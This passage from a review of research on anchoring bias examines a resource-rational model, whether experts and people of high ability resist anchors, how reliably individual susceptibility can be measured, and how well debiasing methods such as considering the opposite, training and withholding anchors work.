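Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust more when errors are costly and less when time is. Online participants predicted when a commuter would board a bus. They saw the timetable, ten earlier departure times and the time at which the commuter had reached the stop, and answered by clicking on a timeline. Their score on each prediction was:

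points = 100 − (error cost × error) − (time cost × response time)

Participants lost either 0 or 10 points per unit of error and either 0 or 30 points per second, but their score could not fall below zero. Every participant worked under all four combinations. In the first experiment, with 24 people after exclusions, the researchers provided no anchor and inferred a starting value from the answers. In the second, 43 people were asked before each prediction whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time.

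Lieder and colleagues measured how closely predictions followed the actual departure times. If predictions rose by 0.4 minutes for each minute that the bus left later, they took this to mean that people had moved 40 percent of the way from the anchor to the correct answer:

| Time cost | Error cost | Adjustment, self-generated anchor | Adjustment, provided anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
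| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People moved furthest from the anchor when errors were penalized and time was not, and least when only time was penalized. This pattern matches the model's predictions for both kinds of anchor. Lieder and colleagues conclude that anchoring might not be a cognitive bias, since people may be reasoning as they should, given how much time and accuracy matter.

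Röseler and colleagues, whose four studies found no stronger anchoring under time pressure, object that this task is so unlike the usual one that its effects may not be anchoring. There is good reason to take the objection seriously, because adjustment was measured by how closely predictions followed the actual departure times, which participants could not have known. If a forecaster knows only that a bus leaves between 0 and 10 minutes late, the best prediction is 5 minutes every time. By this measure, the forecaster has anchored on 5 and never adjusted, although no better prediction was possible. Participants did have useful information about when the commuter reached the stop, but those in a hurry may have paid less attention to it. Their predictions would then follow the departure times less closely even if no anchor was involved.

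The provided anchors also affected predictions, which averaged 12.1 minutes after the high anchor and 10.0 after the low one. In the scenario that Lieder and colleagues quote, the buses were 20 minutes apart, which would make the anchoring index only about 0.1. Checking whether this 2-minute gap shrank when errors were penalized would test the model more directly, but the main analysis concerned how closely predictions followed the departure times.

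The model's developers also fitted it to older experiments, with some success. The results it reproduced included Epley and Gilovich's findings that warnings and cognitive load affect adjustment from self-generated anchors. Later teams could not replicate those findings, which are probably false positives, so reproducing them gives the model little support. The fits also required from 5 to 1,000 adjustments, depending on the experiment. And if people balance accuracy against time, the very large bonus in Nairobi should have noticeably reduced anchoring, but it did not.

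A deeper problem with using the model to defend anchoring is that it explains why a busy person might stop early, but not why anyone should start from a number they know to be meaningless. Starting from a rough first guess would usually take no more time and leave less error to remove. Starting from the anchor makes sense when it might be a hint, but saving time doesn't justify it when the anchor comes from the last digit of one's own phone number.

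### What this means for warnings

Suppose a man reads a warning about anchoring before he answers the Mississippi question. He accepts that anchors can mislead people, but he thinks whoever wrote the question probably knows something about rivers. If he begins with the same beliefs as the woman in the earlier example, he will answer 2,300 miles after an anchor of 3,500 and 1,840 after an anchor of 1,200. A group of people like him would have an anchoring index of 0.2. A researcher might report that the warning had failed to remove the effect, when in fact nobody in the group had tried to remove it because they thought the number deserved some weight.

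Anchoring that persists after a warning is therefore evidence of poor control only if people agree that the anchor should not count. That seems a fair assumption for the students whom Wilson and colleagues warned, since their anchor was only an identification number. It is a weaker assumption when the anchor is part of the question. In their study of river lengths, Röseler and colleagues even presented the anchors as hints and said whether the true length was above or below each one.

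Self-generated anchors are different because nobody has offered a hint. A person who starts from 1776 already knows that the number is wrong. If they stop at 1785 after a warning, they may have failed to correct enough, or they may have decided that a more accurate answer to a trivia question isn't worth more thought.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking people how much weight an anchor deserves and comparing their answers with the weight it has in the group's estimates. If people say 0.2 and the anchoring index is 0.2, they are giving the anchor the weight they intended, even if they are wrong to trust it. If they say 0 and the index is 0.5, they have not managed to remove an influence they reject.

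## Are experts and people of high ability less affected?

Whether experts are less affected by anchoring depends on the kind of expertise. Knowing the answer to the question does seem to reduce anchoring, as one would expect, since people who know a subject well have little need of hints. Years of practice in a job make little difference when they don't supply the answer. The evidence on whether people who reason well are less affected is too poor to settle the matter.

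### Knowing the answer

People who can recall an answer don't have to estimate it. Parents know how many children they have, whatever number they have just considered. It is less obvious how much knowing something about a subject protects people from anchoring.

In the quiz-show study by Wilson and colleagues, students rated how much they knew about the number of countries in the United Nations. The anchor of 1,930 raised estimates only among the less knowledgeable half. The other students gave fairly accurate answers.

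This difference was only just significant (p < 0.04). Students also rated their knowledge after answering, so some may have rated it low because their answer seemed odd. Anyone with a rough idea of how many countries exist could easily reject 1,930.

Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013), in *Knowledge matters*, also found that people who knew more showed smaller anchoring effects, whether they rated their own knowledge or the researchers tested it. In another of their studies, participants from the United States and India tended to show less anchoring on questions about their own country than on questions about the other one. Intelligence or carefulness cannot easily explain this difference, because the same people answered both sets of questions.

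The result for self-rated knowledge in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* agrees with this. *50 Years of Anchoring* reported the same pattern across the published literature, although the abstract of the final version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, no longer mentions it.

A knowledgeable group can have a lower anchoring index without its members being better at resisting anchors, because those who know the answer don't have to estimate. If 30 people in a group of 100 know the length of the Mississippi and the other 70 have an anchoring index of 0.5, the index for the whole group is 0.35. Partial knowledge may also shrink the effect, as the noise account predicts, but it does not remove it.

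### Estate agents

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave estate agents a packet of information about a local house and asked them to appraise its value. The researchers varied the list price in the packet. Agents who saw lower list prices gave lower valuations.

According to Kahneman, the agents had an anchoring index of 41 percent, compared with 48 percent for business students with no experience of selling houses. The students admitted that the list price had influenced them, but the agents insisted that it had not.

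The agents were not necessarily wrong to use the list price. Wilson and colleagues point out that sellers often base it on an appraisal, so it carries some information about what the house is worth. The agents' denials are more revealing, because they mean the agents either did not notice the influence or thought it unprofessional to admit it.

### Legal professionals and random numbers

A sentencing experiment can avoid this ambiguity by using a random number, which carries no information about the crime. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked legal professionals to decide a sentence after considering a possible prison term. In one study, the term came from an irrelevant source. In another, participants learned that it was random, and in a third, they rolled dice to produce it.

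Criminal sentences moved toward the suggested term in all three studies, and participants with more expertise and experience were no less affected. In the dice study, as Kahneman describes it, the researchers loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 9 gave a shoplifter an average sentence of 8 months, while those who rolled a 3 gave an average of 5 months, which gives an anchoring index of 0.5.

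This is one of the most widely retold results in anchoring research, but it comes from a small experiment. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) lists 42, 39 and 52 participants for the three studies, with effects between 0.71 and 0.83 standard deviations. The confidence interval for the dice study runs from about 0.2 to 1.4, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

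Other experiments with legal professionals have found effects of very different sizes. Franck and colleagues (2017) found an effect of 1.75 standard deviations in one study of experienced international arbitrators. In their next study, two comparisons between high and low anchors gave effects of only 0.03 and 0.36. Englich's own 2005 experiments with judicial trainees gave 0.92 and 0.16. Overall, there is good evidence that anchors can influence lawyers, but the results vary too much to treat the 3-month gap in the dice study as a precise estimate.

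Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions, with 6,372 laypeople and 2,177 legal professionals. The average effect was 0.91 standard deviations in studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, and 0.58 in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor. After a trim-and-fill correction for publication bias, these fell to 0.62 and 0.40. Before correction, laypeople and professionals compared as follows:

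| Comparison | Laypeople | Legal professionals |
|---|---|---|
| High anchor and low anchor | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Anchor and no anchor | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Professionals showed slightly less anchoring in both kinds of study, but neither difference was statistically significant. Orr and Guthrie's 2006 meta-analysis of negotiation experiments also found a slightly smaller effect among professionals, but again the difference was not significant. Experience might therefore help a little. Lawyers, for example, know how courts decided similar cases, which gives them other numbers to compare with the anchor.

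The comparison is rough, however, because few studies tested laypeople and professionals on the same case. Differences between the cases could hide an effect of expertise or be mistaken for one. Bystranowski and colleagues also counted 244 law students as professionals. The data can rule out, at most, a very large advantage for people with legal training.

### Doctors' estimates and doctors' decisions

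An anchor that changes the length of a prison sentence changes the decision itself, whereas in medicine a number is often only a step toward a decision. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) tested whether an anchor would affect both doctors' numerical judgments and their decisions.

Researchers mailed a case description to 461 family doctors in Iowa and received 191 replies. It described a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and a low fever, who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in an artery of the lung. Some doctors first said whether the chance of an embolism was more or less than 1 percent, and others whether it was more or less than 90 percent. They all then estimated the chance and chose what to do next.

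The doctors' average estimate was 23 percent after the low anchor and 53 percent after the high one, an anchoring index of about 0.34. But the anchor had practically no relationship with how aggressive their treatment plans were, scored from 1 for waiting, through 2 for ordering tests, to 3 for hospitalization or medication.

One possible explanation is that the decision did not depend much on the estimate. Most of the doctors ordered tests, which may be the right choice for a potentially fatal condition whether its probability is 23 or 53 percent. A three-step scale would also miss small changes in what the doctors wanted to do.

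However, doctors who gave higher estimates tended to choose more aggressive treatment (β = 0.33). If the estimates had caused those choices, the anchor should also have had a small effect on treatment, about 0.17 on the same standardized scale. The study's margin of error was about 0.15, so the missing effect is a little surprising but could be due to chance. The estimates also may not have caused the choices, since a doctor who worries a lot might both give a high estimate and treat aggressively.

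Brewer and colleagues' preferred explanation is that scale distortion and biased recall both pushed the estimates toward the anchor but pushed the treatment choices in opposite directions, so their effects on treatment canceled out. This fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them.

Brewer and colleagues also tested whether accountability reduces anchoring. They told some doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers and might contact them, and asked them to justify their answers in writing. These doctors gave average estimates of 21 percent after the low anchor and 54 percent after the high one, compared with 24 and 53 percent for the others. Accountability clearly did not remove the effect, but the experiment was small and could have missed a reduction of about a third. Doctors in the accountable group were also about half as likely to reply as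 the others, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious or confident.

In a related experiment, 81 patients with HIV estimated the chance that a partner would become infected after a condom broke. Their estimates averaged 43 and 64 percent after the same two anchors, an index of about 0.24. The doctors' index was larger, but the two groups judged different risks, so the difference does not show that doctors are more susceptible than patients.

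### Does reasoning ability help?

*It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) summarizes two economics experiments that studied anchoring using the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions like the bat-and-ball problem. In one of them, Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz (2009) found that people with high scores were less prone to several other biases but no less prone to anchoring.

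In 2010, Bergman's Swedish team repeated the experiment with social security numbers and prices, and also found no link between cognitive reflection and anchoring. But they gave participants a more thorough test of cognitive ability as well. Those who scored above average showed significantly less anchoring than those who scored below average, though the anchor still influenced them.

These results may not conflict. Cognitive reflection may not help with errors that people cannot check, as the Nairobi experiment suggested. General ability might help in another way, for example if able people have a clearer idea of what they would pay for a bottle of wine. A short test also measures ability less precisely than a long one, so it is more likely to miss a real relationship. But when researchers try two tests and only one predicts how strongly people are anchored, chance is also a plausible explanation.

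Stanovich and West found no link between anchoring and scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. Röseler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that the average relationship with anchoring is zero for cognitive ability, cognitive reflection, self-control and the main personality traits. These findings suggest that able people are affected as much as anyone else, but they don't resolve the question, because much of the evidence depends on measuring how susceptible each person is to anchoring, which researchers have not managed to do well.

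### How researchers score a person's susceptibility

A common susceptibility score measures how far a person moved from the anchor to the true value:

score = (estimate − anchor) ÷ (true value − anchor)

A score of 0 means the person repeated the anchor, and a score of 1 means they gave the correct answer. But the score also depends on what the person would have said without an anchor.

Suppose the Mississippi is 2,350 miles long and the anchor is 3,500. A man who would have guessed 2,000 miles gives the anchor a weight of 0.3 and answers 2,450. A woman who would have guessed 3,200 gives it a weight of only 0.1 and answers 3,230. Each person's score is the distance between their answer and the anchor, divided by the distance between the true length and the anchor, so a lower score suggests greater susceptibility. He scores 0.91 and she scores 0.23. She looks far more susceptible, although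 the anchor moved his answer by 450 miles and hers by only 30.

If susceptibility to anchoring is a stable trait, luck of this kind should average out over many questions, and people who stay close to the anchor on one question should tend to do so on others. In data from 41 studies and 9,825 people, Röseler and colleagues found an average correlation between questions of only 0.126. They computed up to four kinds of score for each study, and only 33 of the 146 results exceeded 0.3, a common minimum for a reliable test.

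### Why a null result is weak evidence

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between people. It increases with the number of questions, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Low reliability weakens any correlation with another trait:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the other test)

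Suppose that the true correlation between ability and resistance to anchoring is 0.3, and that the ability test has a reliability of 0.8. With an average correlation of 0.126 between the anchoring questions, a study would have the following prospects:

| Anchoring questions per person | Reliability of the score | Expected correlation | People needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
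| 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 860 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 480 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 230 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 140 |

The typical study in the collection had 151 people and six questions. It would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about four times in ten, and weaker ones more often. We should therefore expect published results to be inconsistent even if ability helps, so a null correlation is weak evidence that it doesn't. A significant correlation from a small study is not very convincing either, because noisy measures also produce false positives.

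The table probably overstates how reliably these scores measure susceptibility to anchoring. Röseler and colleagues found that scores that were consistent across questions usually also depended on whether a person tended to give high or low estimates. If everyone sees only high anchors, a person who habitually guesses high will stay close to all of them and look consistently susceptible.

Answers far from an anchor do not necessarily show less anchoring. Beblo and colleagues asked 188 people in Mannheim what they would charge for ten minutes of office work, after giving them an example with amounts averaging either €0.53 or €5.33. Answers from people with a university degree were on average €7.46 away from the anchor, compared with €2.67 for people without one. The researchers concluded that education reduces anchoring. But nobody could go more than €5.33 below the anchor without asking for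 a negative wage, so the large average distance must come partly from graduates who asked for much more than the example, and they may have been used to higher pay.

In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They gave 78 people 17 usable questions on varied subjects, from the weight of a polar bear to the number of crewed moon landings, with a mix of high and low anchors. They explained anchoring beforehand and asked participants not to let the anchors influence them. The anchors still had a significant effect on 14 of the questions, but three of the four susceptibility scores had a reliability of zero, and the fourth had a reliability of 0.15.

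At the end, participants could visit a web page that compared their susceptibility with other people's. Because the scores were so unreliable, the ranking was mostly luck. If a score has a reliability of 0.15, the most resistant tenth of people on one set of questions will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on that set, but only about 0.26 above it on the next. So a good score cannot show that someone is immune.

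Some tasks do give consistent scores. In these, people make an estimate, receive advice, and can then revise their answer. But Röseler and colleagues argue that a person's own first estimate also acts as an anchor. The score would then show whether someone prefers their own number to another person's, and a stubborn person would appear to resist anchoring.

### Are there any resistant people to find?

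Researchers can study how ability relates to anchoring without scoring each person's susceptibility to it. They can group people by their results on an ability test, assign the anchors at random and compare the anchoring index across groups. Inconsistent answers then make the result less precise but do not shrink the expected difference between the groups. However, this comparison needs far more people than an ordinary anchoring experiment.

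The same method would work for experts and may be the only practical one for now. None of the data sets that Röseler and colleagues used to test reliability contained experts' estimates, so nobody knows whether susceptibility is a more stable trait among people working in their own field.

Susceptibility to anchoring may not be a trait. If anchoring affects everyone to about the same degree, individual scores can be unreliable even when the effect is large, because there are few lasting differences to measure. Susceptibility might also change quickly, so that the same person resists one anchor and follows the next. In either case, people who seem resistant on a particular question may just know more about it.

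## Which methods reduce the effect?

Consider-the-opposite, in which people list reasons why the anchor is wrong, has the best evidence. In three experimental comparisons, it reduced the anchoring effect by between a third and two thirds. Training also seems to help, though the main study had no untrained group. Changing the task can remove an anchor completely, but only if someone recognizes the anchor in time.

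### Asking for arguments against the anchor

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested consider-the-opposite on 44 car mechanics and 16 car dealers in Germany, all with more than five years in the business. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to each expert's workplace, said his girlfriend had dented it, and asked whether it was worth repairing. The expert was told the car's age and mileage and could inspect it.

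The experimenter then told some of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told others that he thought it should sell for about 5,000. He asked each expert whether this was too high or too low, and what the car was really worth. The researchers had chosen the two anchors with the help of another expert, who thought a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500.

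Half of the experts answered an extra question before they gave their estimate. After suggesting a price, the experimenter told them that a friend thought it was too high (for 5,000) or too low (for 2,800), and asked what argued against that price.

| Extra question? | Average after 5,000 marks | Average after 2,800 marks | Difference | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
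| Yes | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 | 0.16 |

The effect fell by 696 marks, leaving only a third of it. But each average comes from 15 people, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 680 marks, so the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to the whole effect.

A smaller anchoring effect also doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Experts who argued against 5,000 marks valued the car at 3,130, less than the independent expert thought a dealer would pay for it. Those who only heard the high anchor valued it at 3,563, within the independent expert's range.

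Mussweiler and Strack considered whether the mechanics were being polite. A mechanic might not want to tell a potential customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, and the friend's doubts would make it easier to be frank. The researchers reply that estimates also rose after the low anchor, where nobody had a reason to be tactful. They add that experts who gave more arguments against the high price tended to give lower estimates (r = −0.39). This correlation is weak support, because it was not significant and no similar correlation appeared for the low anchor. Experts who already thought the car was worth little would also have found more to say against 5,000 marks.

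Another problem is that experts in the comparison group did not hear about the friend, so some of the reduction may have come from learning that a second person disagreed with the price rather than from listing arguments.

### Arguments can overshoot

The second experiment by Mussweiler and Strack removed the friend and the need for politeness. They asked 31 students at the University of Würzburg how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. The anchors were 20 and 80 percent, and the instructions said that they were random. Some students first listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three arguments that it would not, and the rest listed none. The averages below are in standard deviations from the average answer:

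| Arguments listed | Average after 80 percent | Average after 20 percent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| For the event | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Against the event | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

The arguments moved estimates up or down by about half a standard deviation, and the size of the anchoring effect did not depend significantly on which arguments students had listed. The anchor and the arguments seem to have had separate, additive effects. If so, arguing against an anchor shifts the estimate in the other direction but leaves the anchor's influence intact.

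Considering the opposite can overcorrect for the anchor. Students using this method argued against the event after the 80 percent anchor and for it after the 20 percent anchor. Their estimates averaged −0.26 and 0.12, respectively, so they were lower after the high anchor. With about ten students in each group, this reversal could easily be chance. Still, there is no reason to expect three arguments to offset the anchor's effect exactly, and people who don't know how much the anchor affected them can't tell when they have argued enough.

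Mussweiler and Strack claim that one advantage of the method is that people do not need to know the direction or size of the bias. This seems right about size, because anyone can start listing arguments without knowing it. It is less convincing about direction, because a person has to decide whether to argue that the number is too high or too low. In the car experiment, participants did not have to decide this because the experimenter's question specified the direction. The researchers also accept that the method can make an accurate judgment worse if people use it to correct for an influence that never occurred.

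Chapman and Johnson asked people to compare the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. People who then gave one reason that conflicted with the anchor showed no significant anchoring. Those who gave a reason that agreed with it, or no reason, still showed significant anchoring.

### A larger test with public employees

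These experiments were small, and in the one with the cars, a researcher asked for the arguments in person. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) reports that Bradley Adame showed in 2016 that consider-the-opposite could also work online as part of a training program. It gives no figure for how much anchoring remained after the training. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues' own experiment tested whether simply asking for reasons would be enough.

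In one study, 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom made two hypothetical decisions. They decided how many working days staff should have to answer a citizen's email, after considering whether it should be more or less than either 2 or 90 days. They also rated an employee whose score the year before had been either 51 or 91 out of 100. Half of the participants first had to write down two reasons why the anchor might be too low or too high.

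| Decision | Reasons listed? | Average after low anchor | Average after high anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | No | 3.7 | 23.7 | 0.23 |
| Days to answer an email | Yes | 5.2 | 19.0 | 0.16 |
| Performance rating | No | 69.7 | 88.2 | 0.46 |
| Performance rating | Yes | 71.7 | 81.6 | 0.25 |

Listing two reasons left 69 percent of the effect for the emails and 53 percent for the ratings. These reductions are smaller than the one in the car experiment, but they are much better estimates because each group had about 300 people. Listing reasons significantly shifted the average in all four comparisons.

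Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons because asking for more can backfire. In a 2002 experiment they cite, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker tried a similar method against hindsight bias, the tendency to think one knew the outcome all along. Asking for two reasons reduced the bias, but asking for ten did not. People who struggle to find a tenth reason may conclude there was little wrong with the original idea. When Nagtegaal and colleagues tested their scenarios on academics and public employees, most found the third reason noticeably harder to think of than the first two.

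After the 90-day anchor, listing reasons lowered ordinary employees' answers from 25.8 days to 19.5, but managers' answers only from 18.8 to 18.0. Managers may already have had a better idea of a normal deadline. However, Nagtegaal and colleagues did not predict this difference and warn against giving it much weight.

The experiment had no group without an anchor, so it shows that the two averages moved closer together, but not that either moved closer to what people would have said without one. For the ratings, the ideal effect may not be zero, because an employee's score last year is some evidence of how well she works, and a manager who gives it a little weight may be judging sensibly.

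### Does the method depend on biased recall?

Mussweiler and Strack based the consider-the-opposite method on the theory of selective accessibility, to help people recall facts that the anchor does not bring to mind. The evidence for that theory is now much weaker, but the method could work for several other reasons.

Asking people why an anchor might be wrong may help partly because it gives them a direction. Simmons and colleagues found that people who are unsure which way to adjust often think they have moved too far from the anchor. Asking such a person why 3,500 miles might be too long for the Mississippi suggests that the answer is lower, so it may stop them from moving back toward the anchor. Direction is probably not the whole explanation, because *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that telling people the direction had little or no effect, while debiasing reduced anchoring.

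Arguments could also rule out some values a person finds plausible. The man in the earlier example stops at the first plausible value he reaches, so he answers 2,800 miles after an anchor of 3,500 and 1,800 after an anchor of 1,200. If he has to argue against 3,500, he might remember that the country is less than 3,000 miles across and decide that the river can't be longer than 2,500. If he has to argue against 1,200, he might remember how many states the river passes and decide that it must be at least 2,000. His answers would then be 500 miles apart instead of 1,000, and the index would fall from 0.43 to 0.22, even though his memory was never biased toward the anchor. The noise account makes the same prediction.

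Alternatively, participants may lower their answers out of deference, because a request for two reasons why 90 days is too long implies that it is.

Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some people only the direction, giving others a list of arguments that someone else wrote, and asking a third group to find their own. They could also ask people who have seen no anchor to list arguments. If those people's estimates moved just as far, as the experiment on the German election suggests they might, listing arguments would be shifting estimates in general rather than correcting anchoring in particular. Until someone runs these tests, the method's success is poor evidence for selective accessibility.

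### What the pooled studies add

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links debiasing interventions with smaller anchoring effects or none, and the metastudy also found a reduction. This agreement between the two largest projects on anchoring is reassuring because their results on payment conflicted.

A pooled result for "debiasing" is of limited use for choosing a method, because it combines interventions that may work for different reasons, or not at all. Individual experiments on a particular method are a better guide to how much it is likely to reduce anchoring.

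The evidence is thinner for important decisions. Bystranowski and colleagues, quoted in Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, write that debiasing seemed to limit anchoring in the legal studies they pooled, but that the data were too scarce to base policy on.

### Training with a video or a game

A warning describes anchoring in a few sentences, while training takes longer and usually also gives examples and teaches people what to do about the bias. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment, funded by an American intelligence research agency, that tested two kinds of training. The training covered anchoring, projection (assuming that other people think and feel as one does), and the bias of judging probability by how typical something seems.

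Participants in Pittsburgh took a test of all three biases and were then randomly assigned to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. In the video, a narrator defined each bias, actors demonstrated it, and viewers learned strategies such as considering other possible anchors. In the game, players tried to clear their employer of a criminal charge and made judgments along the way that could reveal the biases. After each level, they received the same kind of advice as the viewers, along with feedback on their own answers. Players who had done badly also got extra practice questions.

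Of the 238 people who completed the first session, 192 took another test online 12 weeks later. Anchoring fell after both kinds of training:

| Training | Effect size right after training (d) | Effect size after 12 weeks (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Video | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The improvement hardly faded, even though participants' scores on a quiz about identifying the three biases fell sharply. Among those who watched the video, the average score rose from 39 to 74 out of 100 and then dropped to 52. People may be able to keep a useful habit after forgetting much of the lesson.

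These effect sizes do not measure how much anchoring was left. The published statistics imply that each is people's average improvement divided by the spread of their improvements, so they are not comparable with the 0.825 from the meta-analysis, which measures a difference between two groups.

A more serious limitation is that everyone received training. Without an untrained group, we can't tell how much people would have improved just from taking a similar test a second or third time. The follow-up test may also have reminded them of what they had learned. If the test counted answers near the anchor as biased, people could have improved their scores by giving answers far from every anchor, whether or not this made them more accurate.

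The game was better than the video at reducing projection, but no better at reducing anchoring. This is surprising because feedback and practice should help people learn a skill. One possible reason is that a single person's anchoring can't be measured well enough to give them good feedback. The anchoring tests had reliabilities between 0.52 and 0.62, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for judgments of typicality, so a player's feedback may have depended largely on luck.

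### Does training carry over to real decisions?

People who resist anchors in a test about bias may not do so at work, where nothing reminds them to be careful. The best evidence on this concerns not anchoring but confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave 290 graduate students a single training session against it. MindBlog's *training to reduce cognitive biases* (2019) reprints their summary. The course schedule determined whether students had the training before or after they solved a business case modeled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which they did not know was a test. Those trained beforehand were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

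This is encouraging because nobody prompted the students to use what they had learned. But the case was a classroom exercise, and the schedule did not assign students truly at random. Choosing between two plans also differs from estimating a number. Someone choosing a plan can notice that they have ignored half of the evidence, but someone whose estimate is 300 miles too high may see nothing wrong with it.

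Palm and Andersson (2020), in *Anchor effects in appraisals*, compared property valuations by real estate students before and after their university added behavioral finance, including anchoring, to the course. The anchor still influenced valuations after the change, as research on warnings would suggest. Knowing the theory of anchoring may be less useful than practicing a specific response to it.

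For *Anchor effects in appraisals* (2026), Palm and Bengtsson ran an anchoring experiment in the final exams of valuation courses at two Swedish universities. They randomly gave students a high or low anchor, then asked them to value a property from the prices of comparable sales. The anchor significantly affected students with a social science background but not engineering students. Palm and Bengtsson conclude that an engineering education, with its emphasis on models, protects against anchoring.

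That conclusion goes too far. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two effects are about the same size, and students choose their own degrees, so the groups probably differed in other ways. Still, the idea behind the conclusion is reasonable. A student who calculates a price per square meter from recent sales and multiplies it by the floor area has little need for a starting value, so the anchor has less to influence, even if the student has never heard of anchoring.

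### Changing the task instead of the person

The simplest method is to withhold the anchor, since a number that people never see cannot affect their estimates. Every experiment with a control group that sees no anchor already tests this.

The number has to be withheld from the start, because telling people to disregard it after they have seen it is much less effective. Bystranowski and colleagues list a figure in inadmissible evidence among the anchors that have influenced damages in experiments. Withholding a number also deprives people of useful information when the number is informative. An estate agent who never sees the list price can't be misled by it, but loses whatever the seller's own appraisal could have revealed.

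If people need to see the anchor eventually, they can write down an estimate first. Unlike a warning, this records what they would have said without the anchor. Suppose a woman writes down 2,000 miles for the length of the Mississippi, then hears 3,500 and is inclined to say 2,400. She has moved 400 of the 1,500 miles between her first estimate and the anchor, so she is giving the anchor a weight of about 0.27. She can then decide whether it deserves that much. If it came from a wheel of fortune, she can go back to 2,000.

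It is unclear whether making your own estimate first reduces anchoring. *Pushing Away from Representative Advice* (Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, 2015) compared people who made an estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw the advice first gave *fewer* answers close to it. But the advice in these studies was a typical estimate, and most people would have answered somewhere near it anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence about extreme or meaningless numbers, which are the ones people most need protection from. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether writing down an estimate first lowers the anchoring index in the two-question procedure. The first estimate might also become an anchor, as Röseler and colleagues argue about studies of advice, so people could end up ignoring good information.

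Combining several people's estimates often improves accuracy because their individual errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove the effect of an anchor they have all seen. The anchoring effect is a difference between group averages, so averaging the estimates of a thousand people who considered an anchor of 3,500 miles only measures the biased answer more precisely.

Averaging estimates can help if people have seen different anchors. The experiments by Cheek and colleagues on people's own recent behavior allow a rough check. For the number of stairs climbed, the midpoint between the average estimates after low and high anchors is about 24.0, close to the average of 23.2 from people who saw no anchor. The midpoints for mazes and anagrams were within half a unit of the averages without an anchor, but the midpoint for arithmetic problems was about seven too high. In all four cases, the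 researchers had placed the anchors at equal distances from the true number, which people can't do outside the laboratory when they don't know the answer.

People also have to make their estimates separately. When Jan Lorenz and colleagues let people see each other's answers to factual questions in a 2011 experiment, the answers became more alike without becoming more accurate as a group. In a meeting, the first person to speak can give everyone else an anchor. No experiment seems to have measured how much anchoring remains when people with different anchors combine independent estimates, so the case for this method rests mainly on arithmetic.

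A committee or court could also present more relevant numbers alongside the anchor. Bystranowski and colleagues found that anchoring seemed weaker in legal cases that contained several prominent numbers, and they suggest telling decision-makers the average award in similar cases. That average can be relevant, so being drawn toward it may do no harm. But they also found signs that legal limits on damages act as anchors and may raise the awards they are supposed to hold down.

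Individuals can try something similar on their own. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay on the rationality site LessWrong, suggests throwing away an implausible first guess and then briefly imagining an anchor that is far too extreme in the other direction, but it doesn't present this as a tested method. Bahník's slot-machine experiment gives some reason to doubt that other numbers cancel an anchor, although the numbers in that experiment concerned other objects.

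### Can people be relied on to correct themselves?

Philosophers have drawn conflicting lessons from research of this kind. In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people cannot be relied on to improve their own judgment. They are prone to biases, but they are also overconfident and tend to think they are less biased than others, so they will often not use a method that works even if someone offers it to them. He concludes that others sometimes have to constrain how people inquire without asking them first. One of his examples is the rule that lets a judge keep misleading evidence from a jury.

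In *False Polarization* (2014), Tim Kenyon treats debiasing as a social project but, unlike Ahlstrom-Vij, does not require overruling anyone. He writes mainly about how people who disagree tend to overestimate the distance between their views, but his argument is more general. In his view, the debiasing strategies that seem most natural, such as learning about a bias and trying to avoid it, do not work well. More effective ones usually depend on other people, or on procedures and surroundings that people have to build together.

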